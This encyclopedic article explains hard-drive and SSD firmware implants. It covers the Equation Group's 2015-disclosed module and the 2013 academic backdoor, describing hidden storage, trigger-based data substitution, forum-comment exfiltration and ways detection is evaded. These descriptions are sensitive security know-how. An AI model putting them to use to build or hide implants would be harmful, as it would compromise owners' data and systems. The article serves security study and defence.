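# Storage controller firmware implants, from reprogrammed hard drives to NVMe SSDs

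## How a drive runs its own code and what hidden code there could do

Every hard drive and solid-state drive (SSD) contains a small computer. Its processor, called the controller, handles each read and write by running software called firmware, which is stored on the drive. A storage controller firmware implant is hidden code that an attacker has added to this firmware. The computer that uses the drive is called the host, and its operating system and antivirus programs do not normally check the firmware. An implant there can survive wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

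The best-known case came to light in 2015, when the security company Kaspersky disclosed a hard-drive module belonging to an espionage group known as the Equation Group. Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, had already put a backdoor into an ordinary commercial drive, and Wertenbroek and Dassatti (2024), in *Pandora’s Box in Your SSD*, later built a malicious SSD from a cheap circuit board. Large AI models are a new possible target because a model in training is stored on drives as a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights (the numbers set by training), often with the state needed to resume the run. A drive that holds checkpoints could in principle alter them or keep copies.

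### From power-on to the first read

*Drive Firmware Security*, by the pseudonymous author trulycrisp, describes a drive as a computer inside a computer, with its own processor, working memory, permanent memory and usually a minimal operating system. The other parts are the storage medium (magnetic platters in a hard drive, flash chips in an SSD) and the bus, which carries requests and data between the drive and the host.

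When a drive powers on, its controller runs a short program stored permanently in its own read-only memory. Drive manufacturers do not change this code, according to *Firmware Corruption and Data Recovery* (2017) by the data-recovery firm Gillware. On a hard drive, this code loads a second piece from a small memory chip on the circuit board, which contains just enough code to spin up the platters and find the rest of the firmware. The controller then loads most of the firmware from the platters. Zaddach and colleagues found this sequence on the drive they reverse-engineered, where the second piece could not handle the full protocol for communicating with a host.

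An SSD has no platters to spin, so the sequence is shorter. In trulycrisp's example, an SSD built around a Phison controller, the fixed code searches the flash chips for a marker that identifies the firmware, then loads what follows the marker and runs it. If it finds no marker, it starts a "safe mode" in which the drive can identify itself and accept firmware over the cable but cannot read or write user data. Factories use safe mode to install a drive's first firmware, and repair technicians use it to diagnose dead drives. On both kinds of drive, an implant goes in the rewritable storage that holds all the code that runs after the short fixed program.

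Before the drive can serve requests, the firmware has to set up its translation layer, the table that maps each block number to a physical location. The host addresses the drive as one long row of numbered blocks. When it requests block 5,000,000, the firmware looks up that number, finds the matching page of a flash chip or sector of a platter, and returns the contents. On an SSD, the table changes as the host writes and erases data. *How Hard Drive Firmware Works* (Rossmann, 2026) explains that on a conventional hard drive the table hardly changes, and mostly skips defects found at the factory and reroutes blocks that have failed since. Newer "shingled" hard drives, which overlap their tracks to increase capacity, also move data around constantly.

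A fault that Rossmann sees in his repair business shows how much a drive depends on this table. When part of the table becomes corrupt on certain Western Digital drives, the drive starts up smoothly, reports the right model and capacity, and passes its own health check, but returns zeros for every block. The data may still be on the platters, and a technician can often recover it by rebuilding the table, but the host has no ordinary command that would show the data is still there.

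### Storage that the host does not see

Every drive reserves part of its storage for its own firmware and records, called the system area or, among repair firms, the service area. On a hard drive, it holds the main firmware, the translation table, defect lists, health logs and calibration values unique to that drive. Rossmann says one reason for keeping all this on the platters is that it is far too large for the chip on the circuit board. An SSD keeps the equivalent in flash blocks that the firmware reserves for this purpose.

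The system area can be much larger than its contents. Berkman (2013), in *Hiding Data in Hard-Drive's Service Areas*, measured about 141 MB of reserved space on a 250 GB Western Digital drive and found that the drive used 12 MB of it. A 1 TB model from the same maker reserved about 450 MB and used 52 MB. Berkman wrote a 94 MB file of random data into the unused reserved space on the smaller drive, overwrote the whole drive with zeros and read the file back unchanged. He did this without altering any firmware, by sending the drive undocumented commands from software on the host. The drives are old, and he notes that the sizes vary widely between makers and models, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a current drive would hold.

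SSDs have a second hidden reserve, called over-provisioning, which is flash capacity that the drive withholds from the user. The controller cannot overwrite a page of flash without first erasing the whole block that contains it, so it writes new data to a fresh location and clears the old copy later. The spare capacity improves performance by giving the controller room to do this, and it also provides replacements for blocks that wear out. Unlike the system area, over-provisioning has no fixed address. Flash that is currently spare may later hold a user's file, and newly spare flash may still contain an old version of one.

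### Commands that reach the firmware

Berkman's undocumented commands were vendor commands, which manufacturers build in for testing, repair and low-level access. Depending on the drive, they can read and write the controller's memory, address the flash chips directly or change internal settings. trulycrisp says all modern drives have some, because manufacturers consider them essential for production and diagnosis. Leaks and reverse engineering have made some of them public, and data-recovery firms depend on them. Manufacturers generally lock the sensitive ones by having the drive issue a challenge that only someone with the right key can answer.

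The public standards include a firmware update command, so replacing the firmware does not require a vendor command. Microsoft's *Upgrading Firmware for an NVMe Device* describes the procedure for NVMe, the interface that most modern SSDs use. The administrator sends the new firmware to one of the drive's firmware slots and then activates that slot. Some slots are read-only, and others may hold an older version in case the update has to be reversed. Drives certified for Windows can be updated while running, although some updates need a restart to finish. NVIDIA's *Updating NVMe Device Firmware* describes a similar procedure for the Micron SSDs in its DGX B300 AI server, where the new firmware takes effect immediately, without a reset.

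This helps anyone who maintains thousands of drives, but it also helps an intruder with administrator rights on the host, who needs no physical access to the drive. Zaddach and colleagues point out that malware with those rights could install altered firmware using the manufacturer's own update tool. The main obstacle is firmware signing, although this protection has failed on some drives. A drive that uses it stores a public key and accepts new firmware only if that key verifies a signature made with the manufacturer's private key.

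### Why wiping a drive leaves its firmware alone

Formatting a drive, filling it with zeros and reinstalling the operating system all use ordinary writes to numbered blocks. The firmware has no block number, so these writes can't reach it. NVMe makes this separation explicit. According to Swissbit's *FFU with NVMe CLI Tool*, an administrator addresses a firmware update to the controller, whereas user data belongs to a "namespace", a separate target with its own name. The attack that Zaddach and colleagues describe relies on this separation. Once the firmware carries the implant, the malware on the host can delete itself, and the infection survives both a format and a reinstallation.

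NVMe drives also offer a stronger erasure command, Sanitize. Geldman and Hatfield, who work for the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, say it covers everything that is, was or could be user data. By that description, it covers over-provisioned space, which a simple overwrite can miss, but not the firmware. A more basic problem is that the drive's own firmware carries out the command. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) lists a possible compromise of that firmware among customers' concerns about erasure.

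Writing genuine firmware over an implant may not remove it, because the firmware already running receives the update and could discard it while reporting success. Checking the firmware is also difficult. Electronic Design's *Hacking Hard Drives and Other Nasties* quotes Costin Raiu of Kaspersky, who warned that most hard drives have functions for writing firmware and none for reading it back. That is largely true for an ordinary owner but slightly overstated as a general claim, because repair technicians do read the system area with vendor commands. If the suspect firmware is running at the time, however, it handles those commands and could return false data. A more trustworthy reading requires starting the controller from the technician's own code or taking the memory chip off the board, and few people could do that across a data centre.

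### The five powers of a dishonest drive

An implant's reach depends partly on the bus that connects the drive to the host. Most hard drives and many older SSDs use SATA, where the circuitry that copies data into the host's memory belongs to the host. An NVMe drive contains that circuitry itself and connects over PCI Express (PCIe), the fast internal bus that graphics and network cards also use. It moves data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the host's memory without going through the processor. To save a file, the processor leaves a request in a queue in memory and signals the drive, which fetches the request, copies the data out of memory and records that it has finished. Wertenbroek and Dassatti stress that only the IOMMU, host hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, keeps the drive to the parts of memory meant for it, and that the IOMMU works only if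 it is switched on and configured properly.

An implant could read what the drive stores, give the host different data from what is stored, keep data the host told the drive to delete, stop the drive from working, or access the host's memory.

Reading data is the simplest thing for hidden code to do, because all the data passes through the controller. Wertenbroek and Dassatti imagine a drive that spends years searching its own contents for private access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The controller receives numbered blocks, not named files, so searching for a particular file requires extra code to interpret the file system. That was easy on their device, which ran a full copy of Linux, but it would probably be harder in the limited memory of an ordinary drive.

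More subtly, the drive could supply an altered version of a certain program when the host reads it at startup, then the genuine one on every later read. An administrator who inspected the file afterwards on the same machine would find nothing wrong with it.

Even drives with unmodified firmware keep deleted data for a while. Rossmann reports that when Windows formats a shingled hard drive, the firmware often just clears part of its translation table. Every block then reads as zero, although the old contents may still be on the platters. An implant could do the same for one chosen file, returning zeros to the host while keeping the file in over-provisioned space or the system area.

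A drive could also stop working on a date the attacker chose in advance, or encrypt its own contents as ransomware does. Nothing on the host can prevent this. To the owner it would look much like an ordinary hardware failure, and the remedy for both is a backup on another device. A backup on drives of the same model would not help if they all carried the implant and failed together.

A drive needs DMA to access host memory, so in practice only NVMe drives can do it. If no IOMMU is active, the drive could copy a password or an encryption key directly from memory, and Wertenbroek and Dassatti have timed attacks of this kind on real computers. They also found that, as of 2024, Fedora Linux left the IOMMU off by default, Ubuntu had turned it on and then reversed the change because of graphics problems, and some machines shipped with it disabled at a level below the operating system. These defaults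 are a poor guide to AI clusters, because their operators configure their own servers. But even a working IOMMU does not separate devices in the same group, such as those behind the same PCIe switch, so a drive might be able to interfere with a network card in its group.

Encryption can limit what an implant does, depending on where it happens. A self-encrypting drive encrypts data itself, so its controller handles both the unencrypted data and the key. This protects the data if someone steals the unplugged drive, but not against an implant in the controller. Host-side encryption, such as BitLocker on Windows or dm-crypt on Linux, encrypts the data before it reaches the drive. An implant can still keep, damage or withhold the encrypted blocks, but it cannot read them or predict the effect of changing them. Wertenbroek and Dassatti cite reports that software encryption leaves 50 to 80 percent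 of a drive's original performance, and they give this as the reason people generally do without it. Host-side encryption also fails if the key is stored unprotected on the same drive or in host memory that the drive can reach by DMA, because an implant can then take the key and read everything.

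## The Equation Group's hard-drive module, disclosed in 2015

On 16 February 2015, at a security conference in Cancún, Kaspersky announced that it had discovered an espionage group with a tool for rewriting hard-drive firmware. Kaspersky (2015) called the tool the first known malware capable of infecting hard drives. The company chose the name Equation Group because the group favored encryption, and declined to say which country the group worked for.

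The longest account, Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), traces the group's operations back to 2001 and possibly to 1996. Kaspersky's researchers discovered the group while studying a different spying program on a computer in the Middle East. They called the computer "The Magnet of Threats" because so many espionage groups had infected it. One module on it belonged to none of the groups they knew, and investigating it led them to the rest of the Equation Group's tools.

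Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries. Because the group's malware can delete itself, the company assumed the true total over the years was in the tens of thousands. Reuters' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough US spying programme* (2015) reported the most infections in Iran, followed by Russia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. The targets included governments, armed forces, telecoms and energy companies, nuclear researchers, banks, encryption developers, and Islamic activists and scholars. These figures cover everyone the group infected, and Kaspersky published no separate list for the hard-drive tool.

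### A plug-in for a few chosen victims

The group usually infected a computer in stages. A small program first checked whether the machine belonged to someone of interest. If it did, the operators installed a full espionage platform. Kaspersky named the older version EquationDrug and the newer one GrayFish. Operators could add plug-in modules to either platform as needed. The hard-drive tool was one of these modules, a Windows file called nls_933w.dll.

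The module could replace a drive's firmware with a version supplied by the operators, which would let the infection survive a format or a reinstalled operating system. It also let the group's other plug-ins read and write hidden sectors of the drive, which could hold stolen data until someone collected it. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, said that because GrayFish runs from the moment the computer starts, it could also capture the owner's disk-encryption password and save it in the hidden sectors. That would defeat host-side encryption, but Kaspersky did not report finding such a password on a drive.

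Kaspersky called the module "extremely rare" and identified only a few victims. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told Threatpost, a security news site the company owned, that the group used the module only against very important targets to avoid exposing a valuable tool.

In its count of victims, Kaspersky was counting computers on which it had found the installer. It had no way to check from the host whether their drives carried an implant, and it would have missed any computer from which the operators had removed the installer after using it. Reuters wrote that Kaspersky had found a few computers "with the hard-drive infections", whereas Kaspersky's own report describes victims whom the group "targeted" with the module.

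### What changed between 2010 and 2013

Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module. Their dates come from timestamps that the programmers' software wrote into the files. Programmers can forge these, but trulycrisp, who later analysed the earlier version, thinks its date is probably genuine because it fits the rest of the file.

| | Version 3.0.1 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the file | June 2010 | May 2013 |
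| Platform | EquationDrug | GrayFish |
| Categories of drive | 6 | 12 |
| Hard drives | Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor, Samsung | The same makers, plus Hitachi and Toshiba |
| SSDs | None listed | Some Micron and OCZ models, among others |
| Sample available to the public | Yes | No |

A category is a family of drives that respond to the same low-level commands, so one maker can appear in several. One category added by 2013 covered OCZ, OWC, Corsair and Mushkin, which suggests that their SSDs shared a controller. Another covered Hitachi drives and some IBM-branded drives.

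The lists show only which drives the module could recognise and send commands to, although Reuters described the coverage as "essentially the entire market". The replacement firmware came from outside the module, so the lists do not show that the group had a working implant for every model. Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* (2015) explains that this would be unlikely because each model is different, and an attacker has to fit new code into the existing firmware without breaking any of its normal functions. Kaspersky estimated that this took months of development and millions in investment, and thought that even the Equation Group could not keep up with every new model.

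### How the 2010 version worked

Independent research has depended on version 3.0.1, the only version with a public sample. A study on the personal blog Malware Analysis Space (2025) used the same sample. An analysis by trulycrisp is much more detailed than Kaspersky's and includes a test of the module's commands on a Western Digital laptop drive made in April 2010.

The file contains the module and a small Windows driver that passes commands to the hard drive. The driver's August 2001 timestamp is almost certainly false, because the programmers built the driver with a version of Microsoft's software that came out in February 2002.

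The module offered about twenty separate operations, which the operators called one at a time from their own server. It did not infect a drive automatically once it was running. One operation listed the drives in the computer, another selected a drive by its serial number, and others copied parts of the drive's system area or wrote new contents there. Because most of the decisions took place on the server, the operators could have copied a victim's firmware, prepared an altered version elsewhere and sent it back, although nobody outside the group has seen them do it. This arrangement also protected the implant, because an investigator who captured the module would learn how the group communicated with drives but would not get the firmware it installed.

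The programmers had separated the code specific to each maker from the code common to all of them. Each of the six drive families had its own routines for reading and writing physical locations on the platters and for finding the group's hidden data. The code that managed the hidden data used those routines and worked the same way on every drive. Copying out the system area and writing it back depended much more on the maker, and each family had its own code and data format for doing so. To support a new family, the programmers also had to write checks to recognise its drives.

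The common part included a format for storing data in the system area. Unused space there may be split into several stretches, so the format joined them into one continuous area and divided it into numbered allocations. A header recorded where everything was. A single allocation could hold up to about 33.5 MB, which is plausible given that Berkman hid 94 MB in the system area of a Western Digital drive.

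Only two of the allocations could hold large amounts of data, and trulycrisp worked out their likely purposes from how the code used them. One was paired with a small record of settings, and the routines that probably installed the implant also wrote to it. trulycrisp concludes that it most likely held a program that the computer would run at startup. PCs of the time started by reading the first block of the disk, the master boot record (MBR), and running the code in it. An implant could wait for that read and return the attackers' code in place of the real block, a technique called MBR substitution.

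The module read and wrote the other large allocation without interpreting its contents, as one would expect if the allocation were covert storage for stolen files. That is how trulycrisp labels it, again as a probability. The module also skipped one range of allocation numbers when it erased the rest, possibly because the implant needed that range.

On the test drive, trulycrisp used the module's method to copy the contents of the circuit board's memory chip and 24 of the 29 system-area files that the module looks for. The module's write operation rejected any package that included a copy of the memory chip, but accepted new system-area files along with the startup program and its settings. The group probably used this operation to install its implant, since the system area holds much of the firmware.

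### A check for an implant already in place

trulycrisp disagrees with Kaspersky about one routine for Western Digital drives. Kaspersky reported that the module read data from the drive, searched it for processor instructions that do nothing, and used the result in later writes. It described this as part of rewriting the firmware. Such instructions can be useful places to insert new code, so Kaspersky may have thought that the module was looking for somewhere to patch.

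trulycrisp followed the routine further. The data comes from the controller's working memory, and the module examines a table near the start of it which tells the processor where to go when something interrupts its work. One slot in the table has no use and normally holds an instruction that does nothing. The module compares the table with four known patterns. If one matches, it takes a number stored nearby, treats that number as a location on the platters, and goes there to find the header of the group's hidden storage.

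Factory firmware would not need to store such a number, because the group invented both the format of the location and the header that the module checks for there. An implant could store the number in the table's spare space so that the module could find the implant's data. The drive must therefore already be infected when this routine succeeds. The module is checking which version of the implant is present and getting the location of its storage.

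None of the four patterns matched on the test drive, which had its original firmware. This alone is weak evidence, because a search for places to patch could also have failed on that model. The code's behavior after a match is stronger evidence, because it makes sense only if an implant has left the number there. The correction is therefore convincing, even though trulycrisp had no infected drive to test.

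The sample's code distinguishes between four kinds of altered firmware, which suggests that the Equation Group had several working versions for Western Digital drives by 2010. A tool that only searched for places to patch would be weaker evidence, because it might have belonged to a project that never worked. In principle, a defender could run the same check on an old drive of this type, although it would find only these versions.

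### The implant that nobody has published

Nobody has published the implant. "We don't have the firmware itself," Kamluk told Threatpost, and he considered the firmware, more than the module's code, the sophisticated part of the attack. Kaspersky wrote in a blog post that the functions of the modified firmware "remain unknown". trulycrisp's analysis later clarified how the host communicated with the implant but did not recover it.

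Kaspersky's claims about persistence are partly inferences, since it did not describe an infected drive restoring malware to a host. Its main report stated flatly that the infection survived formatting and reinstallation. Its press release was more careful about the mechanism, saying that the malware "may" protect a sector from deletion or replace it with a malicious one during startup. The blog post called reinfection of a new operating system theoretically possible. These claims are reasonable, because ordinary writes do not reach the firmware and MBR substitution would give hidden code a way back onto the host.

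The module has operations for installing code and managing hidden storage, neither of which requires the implant to interpret the owner's files. The published analyses do not show the implant searching through files, changing them as the host read them, or secretly keeping copies of deleted ones, though it might have done some of these things.

Kamluk thought very few people could recognise malicious code in a drive's firmware, even after an expert had extracted it. When a reader commenting on Kaspersky's announcement asked why owners could not just reinstall clean firmware, Raiu replied that this did not always help, because an update leaves some areas of the firmware untouched. He added that in one case the update had failed because the drive already had the latest version. He wanted drives to verify firmware signatures, include a switch that blocked writes to the firmware, and provide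 an easy way to read it. Kaspersky advised owners to throw away a suspect drive and buy another.

### The evidence that the NSA built it

The best public match for the module is a page in a US National Security Agency (NSA) catalogue of spying tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Lawfare that the catalogue dated from 2008 and *Der Spiegel* published it in 2013. He did not believe that Edward Snowden, who leaked many other NSA documents, had leaked this one.

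*IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduced the page for a tool of that name. The tool implanted the hard-drive firmware of desktop and laptop computers and started its software through MBR substitution. It supported drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four makers as version 3.0.1 of the module. Operators could install it over a network or by intercepting the computer on its way to the buyer. It did not support computers with RAID hardware, which makes several drives act as one. The page listed its status as "Released / Deployed".

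The list of makers is a striking match, and the page came out more than a year before Kaspersky's announcement. The startup method is weaker evidence because trulycrisp inferred it from incomplete information and used the catalogue's term for it, so knowledge of the catalogue may have influenced the inference. The page also contains no code to compare with the module. The forum post *Vendor-specific ATA commands used by NSA malware* (2021) states that the module is IRATEMONK's installer. This is probably right, but the public evidence for it is based on resemblance.

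Names inside the malware also point towards the NSA. Kaspersky found a keylogger, which records what someone types, codenamed GROK, and the same codename appears in documents published by *Der Spiegel* that mention a keylogger. Kaspersky also found the names STRAITACID and STRAITSHOOTER, while the IRATEMONK page mentions a tool called STRAITBAZZARE. A reader commenting on Kaspersky's announcement quoted an NSA document, which he dated to 2006, that offered projects for interns. One project was to alter a hard drive's firmware so that it reported half its capacity and hid the rest. If the quotation is accurate, the agency was interested in covert storage of this kind four years before the date of the public sample.

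In its study of the EquationDrug platform, Kaspersky found that the timestamps fitted office hours in a time zone three or four hours behind Universal Time, assuming the programmers started work at eight or nine in the morning. The US East Coast is four hours behind in summer and five in winter, so the fit is good but not exact. The text in the code also suggested English-speaking developers. These clues are easy to fake, and Kaspersky said it could not fully trust the timestamps. Its list of working dates includes 23 August 2001, the date on the driver that trulycrisp considers forged.

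Some evidence concerns the group as a whole. Its Fanny worm used two undisclosed software flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Kaspersky concluded that the developers of Fanny and Stuxnet were either the same people or working closely together, and Reuters described Stuxnet as an NSA-led weapon. In January 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released more of the files. According to *Analysis of the Equation Group’s EQUATION DRUG Platform*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, they included an Equation Group component and plug-ins for DanderSpritz, which Antiy identifies as an NSA tool. This supports the attribution of the platform but is only indirect evidence about who wrote the hard-drive module.

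Reuters also cited two anonymous sources. A former NSA employee said Kaspersky's analysis was correct and that people at the agency valued these programs as highly as Stuxnet. A former intelligence operative confirmed that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations had used it. In the version of the story carried by Lincoln Daily News (2015), an NSA spokeswoman said the agency knew of Kaspersky's report but would not comment on it publicly.

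The NSA is by far the most likely developer, because the catalogue, the codenames and the former officials all point to it and nothing published points clearly to anyone else. That conclusion would not apply to every hard-drive implant. Schneier (2015), in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, warned that the group's techniques were not exclusive to the NSA and that China used similar ones. He expected criminals to have their own versions within three to five years.

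### Whether the group needed the makers' source code

Raiu told Reuters that the group must have had access to the source code, the human-readable program from which a manufacturer builds its firmware. He said there was "zero chance" of rewriting a drive's firmware from public information. This raised the question of whether the manufacturers had helped.

Kaspersky made a weaker claim elsewhere. Kamluk thought the group had probably obtained internal manuals, stolen by an insider or in a separate attack, and the company also mentioned internal documentation in its blog post. A manual might list the commands a drive accepts and explain its system area, whereas source code would show how the whole firmware works. Kamluk added that the group did not have to exploit an error in the drives, because the makers had left open a way to install new firmware. The hard part was understanding the existing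 firmware well enough to change it safely.

Raiu's claim about public information was too strong even in 2015, because Zaddach and colleagues had already used such information to build their hard-drive backdoor. In May 2015, three months after the disclosure, MalwareTech's *hard disk firmware hacking part 5* reported injecting code into a drive's firmware, both with physical access to the drive and by running a program on the host. More recently, icode4.coffee's *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1* described a hobbyist's project to alter the firmware of hard drives and SSDs from several makers to exploit a bug in the Xbox 360.

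None of these projects matches what the Equation Group built. Learning to alter one drive is much easier than supporting six drive families by 2010 and twelve by 2013, with tools reliable enough for operators to use remotely on a computer they could not risk breaking. A large, well-funded team could perhaps have done this by reverse engineering alone, but internal documents would have saved a great deal of work.

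trulycrisp found some direct support for this. Many of the commands that the module sends to Western Digital drives appear in a 2006 manual for one of the company's internal tools, a copy of which is now online. The command that the module uses to read the controller's memory does not appear there, and trulycrisp could not find it documented anywhere else. The author of the 2021 forum post had a similar experience. After extracting the commands from the same sample, the author could identify only some of them and asked data-recovery specialists about the rest. trulycrisp concludes that the developers probably had at least some internal documentation or other resources from the makers.

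This conclusion is better supported than Raiu's. It explains the obscure commands and the wide coverage without assuming that anyone handed over source code. It is still an inference, and the manual does not show how the group got its information. Copies of such documents circulate among repair technicians, so the developers could have found one without the maker's knowledge.

Former intelligence operatives told Reuters that the NSA had several ways to get source code, including asking for it directly and posing as a software developer. The government can also request a security audit of products that a company wants to sell to the Pentagon. Vincent Liu, a former NSA analyst, said that the NSA usually did these audits and that it was "a pretty small leap" to think it kept the code. He offered no evidence that the agency had obtained drive firmware this way.

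Western Digital, Seagate and Micron told Reuters that they knew nothing about the spying programs. Toshiba and Samsung declined to comment, and IBM did not reply. Only Western Digital said specifically that it had not given its source code to government agencies, which could be true even if the group had worked from the company's manuals. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, judged that it was hard to reach a reliable conclusion about whether the companies had collaborated.

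## A hard-drive backdoor built by academics in 2013

In 2013, Zaddach and seven colleagues showed that outsiders could build a hard-drive backdoor without the manufacturer's source code or help. The researchers came mainly from the French research institute EURECOM, IBM's Zurich laboratory and two American universities. They presented the work that December at ACSAC, a computer security conference in New Orleans. They estimated the effort at about ten person-months and concluded that criminals with moderate funding could do the same.

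Kaspersky disclosed the Equation Group's implant fourteen months later. Vice's *The NSA's Undetectable Hard Drive Hack Was First Demonstrated a Year Ago* overstated the similarity when it claimed that the paper "reads almost exactly like" Kaspersky's account. The Equation Group's implant probably ran the attackers' code on the host at startup, whereas the academic backdoor ran entirely inside the drive. Zaddach and colleagues chose this design because security software can detect malware once it moves into the host's memory.

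### Learning how the drive worked

The drive was an ordinary SATA model that the paper does not name. Zaddach showed its startup messages in a 2014 conference talk, *Exploring the impact of a hard drive backdoor*, and they identify it as a Seagate with permanent startup code from December 2007. The researchers found almost the same design in a second drive from the same product family, and a similar design when they looked briefly at a drive from another big manufacturer.

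Zaddach and colleagues expected that moving the backdoor to another model from the same maker would take little extra work, but they did not port it to check. If they were right, most drives would have been within an attacker's reach, since Seagate and Western Digital made almost 90 percent of all hard drives at the time. Kaspersky thought the attacker's task was harder, because the code must be adapted to each model.

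The researchers first needed a copy of the firmware. The manufacturer's update files contained most of it, but in an undocumented format. The drive also had a diagnostic serial port, on the small pins beside its data connector, and users of a data-recovery forum had already described how to use it. The port gave access to a menu of hundreds of commands, some of which displayed the controller's memory. They used these commands to copy the firmware while it was running.

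Understanding the copy took much longer. The code contained almost no readable text and ran on an operating system specific to the drive. Programmers usually study unfamiliar code with a debugger, which stops a program at a chosen point so they can inspect it. This controller had no working hardware support for one, so the researchers wrote a small debugger and loaded it into the controller's memory through another menu, available at startup. As the firmware loaded its later stages, it kept overwriting the debugger, so they had to find and modify every routine that loaded new code.

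The drive crashed so often that Zaddach and colleagues built a computer-controlled switch to cut and restore its power. Some drives did not survive the research, as the team acknowledged in a March 2014 talk.

The researchers eventually understood the update format well enough to pack the original firmware and their own code into a file that the manufacturer's update tool could install. They considered that malware on a victim's computer could install the backdoor, or that an attacker could rent a server from a hosting company, infect its drive and return it, leaving the backdoor in place for the next customer.

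### Replacing data on its way to the platters

When the host writes data, this drive holds the data in memory and acknowledges the write. The firmware then combines neighbouring blocks and passes them to the code that moves the head and writes to the platters. Zaddach and colleagues put their backdoor just before that last step. Because the drive has already acknowledged the write, the host is less likely to notice any delay. The firmware also calculates the checksums that protect each block, so hidden code could presumably produce valid ones for altered data.

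The backdoor checks the start of each block for a trigger, a short sequence of bytes chosen by the attacker. Blocks without the trigger pass through unchanged. When the trigger is present, the backdoor follows the instruction that comes with it and writes different data in place of the block.

The same technique could sabotage a particular program. The paper's example is the Unix program that checks passwords at login. The backdoor would recognise a critical part of the program as it was written to the drive and substitute a version that lets the attacker in. The researchers said their prototype could already support this attack. Reinstalling the operating system would not help, because the installer would write the program to the same drive.

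Replacing data during a write leaves the false version on the platters. Anyone who later read the file from the drive and compared it with a good copy would find the change, unless the drive also altered what it returned. A check immediately after the write could miss the change, because the host might use the correct copy still in its own memory.

The researchers also tested whether an owner could detect the backdoor from a drop in speed. They connected the drive to a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and used IOZone, a standard test program, to write and rewrite a 100 MB file. They bypassed the computer's cache, which keeps recently used data in memory, so that any delay in the drive would show. Over 30 runs, the average speed was 37.91 MB per second with the original firmware and 37.57 with the backdoor, a loss of 0.9 percent. With the cache on, they could not tell the two apart.

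The backdoor measurably slowed writes, but changing the cable made a bigger difference. An owner would need earlier measurements from the same drive to have any chance of noticing the slowdown. The test covered ordinary writes, so the result reflects the time spent checking each block and excludes the time needed to carry out an attacker's request.

Reading stored data was harder than changing writes. To fetch a block that the host had not requested, the backdoor had to call one of the firmware's internal functions, and several calls in a row made the drive unstable. The researchers did not pursue the bug further because their aim was to show that the attack was feasible. Zaddach later described a simpler method. The backdoor remembers which block the attacker wants and waits for the host to read a certain other block. It then changes the block number in the host's request, so the firmware's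 normal code fetches the attacker's block instead. This should avoid the calls that made the drive unstable, although his slides give no separate measurements for the method.

### Getting stored data out through a web forum

A hard drive has no network connection of its own, so Zaddach and colleagues reached the backdoor through a web server that stored its data on the drive. Their example was a forum that saved visitors' comments in a database.

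The attacker posts a comment containing the trigger and the number of a block on the drive. The web server passes the comment to the database, which saves it in a file, and the operating system sends the file's blocks to the drive. The drive's backdoor finds the trigger and replaces part of the comment with the contents of the requested block. When the attacker reloads the page, the forum displays those contents in the comment. The server's software is unmodified, and the exchange looks much like any other visit to the site.

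Passing the comment through so much other software causes some practical problems. A stored block can contain bytes that a web page cannot display, so the backdoor converts the block to plain text, which makes it a third longer. The database and file system also add their own data and split the comment at unpredictable places. The researchers therefore made the comment long and repetitive, so that at least one complete section would contain only the attacker's request and the backdoor could overwrite it without damaging the database. The repetition also made it very unlikely that ordinary data would trigger the backdoor.

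Caching caused most of the delay. Linux keeps recently saved data in the host's memory and reads it from there, so at first the attacker sees the original comment. The stolen data appears only after Linux removes that copy and reads from the drive again. An attacker can wait for this or post many dummy comments to fill the cache sooner.

The researchers measured the backdoor's speed on an emulated drive because repeated reads made the real one unstable. They added the backdoor to QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, and ran a forum on a virtual computer with 1 GB of memory. Posting 500 comments took 10.7 seconds, and the stolen data came back after another 9.7 seconds. Each comment yielded 3 KB, for an overall speed of 74 KB per second. Copying a 1 TB drive at that speed would take about five months, so an attacker would do better to look for particular files.

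Because the drive handles only numbered blocks, the attacker has to work out which blocks belong to which file. The researchers wrote a program that did this automatically from the attacker's computer. It requested the block that describes how the disk is divided, then parts of the file system's index, and followed the index folder by folder to the Linux file that stores scrambled passwords. This took nine requests and 40 seconds, most of which was spent waiting for the cache.

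These results show that the method can work through a complete chain of ordinary server software. They don't reliably predict its speed on other servers, because the delay depends mainly on the server's memory and workload. A server with more memory would usually keep each comment in its cache longer, and a busier one would remove it sooner.

Zaddach also pointed out a limitation in larger systems that use RAID to spread data over several drives. Each drive has only part of the data, so an infected drive might hold the index entry for a file but not the file itself. He suggested that the backdoor could instead infect the host's startup code or the programs it loads. That would be faster and would get around host-side encryption, but it would lose much of the stealth that made the original design attractive.

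### Defences and their weaknesses

Zaddach and colleagues recommended encrypting stored data, provided that the drive does not manage the key and cannot get it from the host's memory. They thought few computers met this condition in 2013.

The researchers could not establish how many drives used signed firmware. They found evidence of signing in some RAID controllers and USB sticks, but these appeared to be exceptions. A signature check would block their altered update file, but it would not stop someone with physical access from swapping the whole drive for one with a backdoor, and attackers sometimes steal signing keys. The drive also checks the signature only when it loads the code, so an attacker who found a programming error in the firmware might be able to change the code while it was running. The firmware that the researchers examined had none of the modern protections against this.

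Antivirus programs and network monitors could search for a known trigger. This might work against an attacker who used the same trigger on thousands of computers. A more careful attacker could use a different trigger for each victim, change it over time or encrypt the messages, so the researchers did not consider such searches strong protection.

The researchers proposed a new check that would use the host's cache. After writing a block, the host would sometimes read it back from the drive and compare it with the copy in memory. An attacker might predict when the host would discard that copy and wait until then, so they suggested discarding some copies at random. They expected the slowdown to be acceptable but did not build the system. The check is well suited to detecting their own backdoor because it leaves false data on the platters. A drive could evade the check by returning the correct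 data for some time after each write, but it would then have to store both versions.

Another possibility was attestation, in which a device proves which firmware it is running. Some methods at the time measured how quickly the device answered a challenge, on the assumption that hidden code would slow it down. The researchers thought this would fail on a hard drive because reading firmware from the platters takes an unpredictable amount of time.

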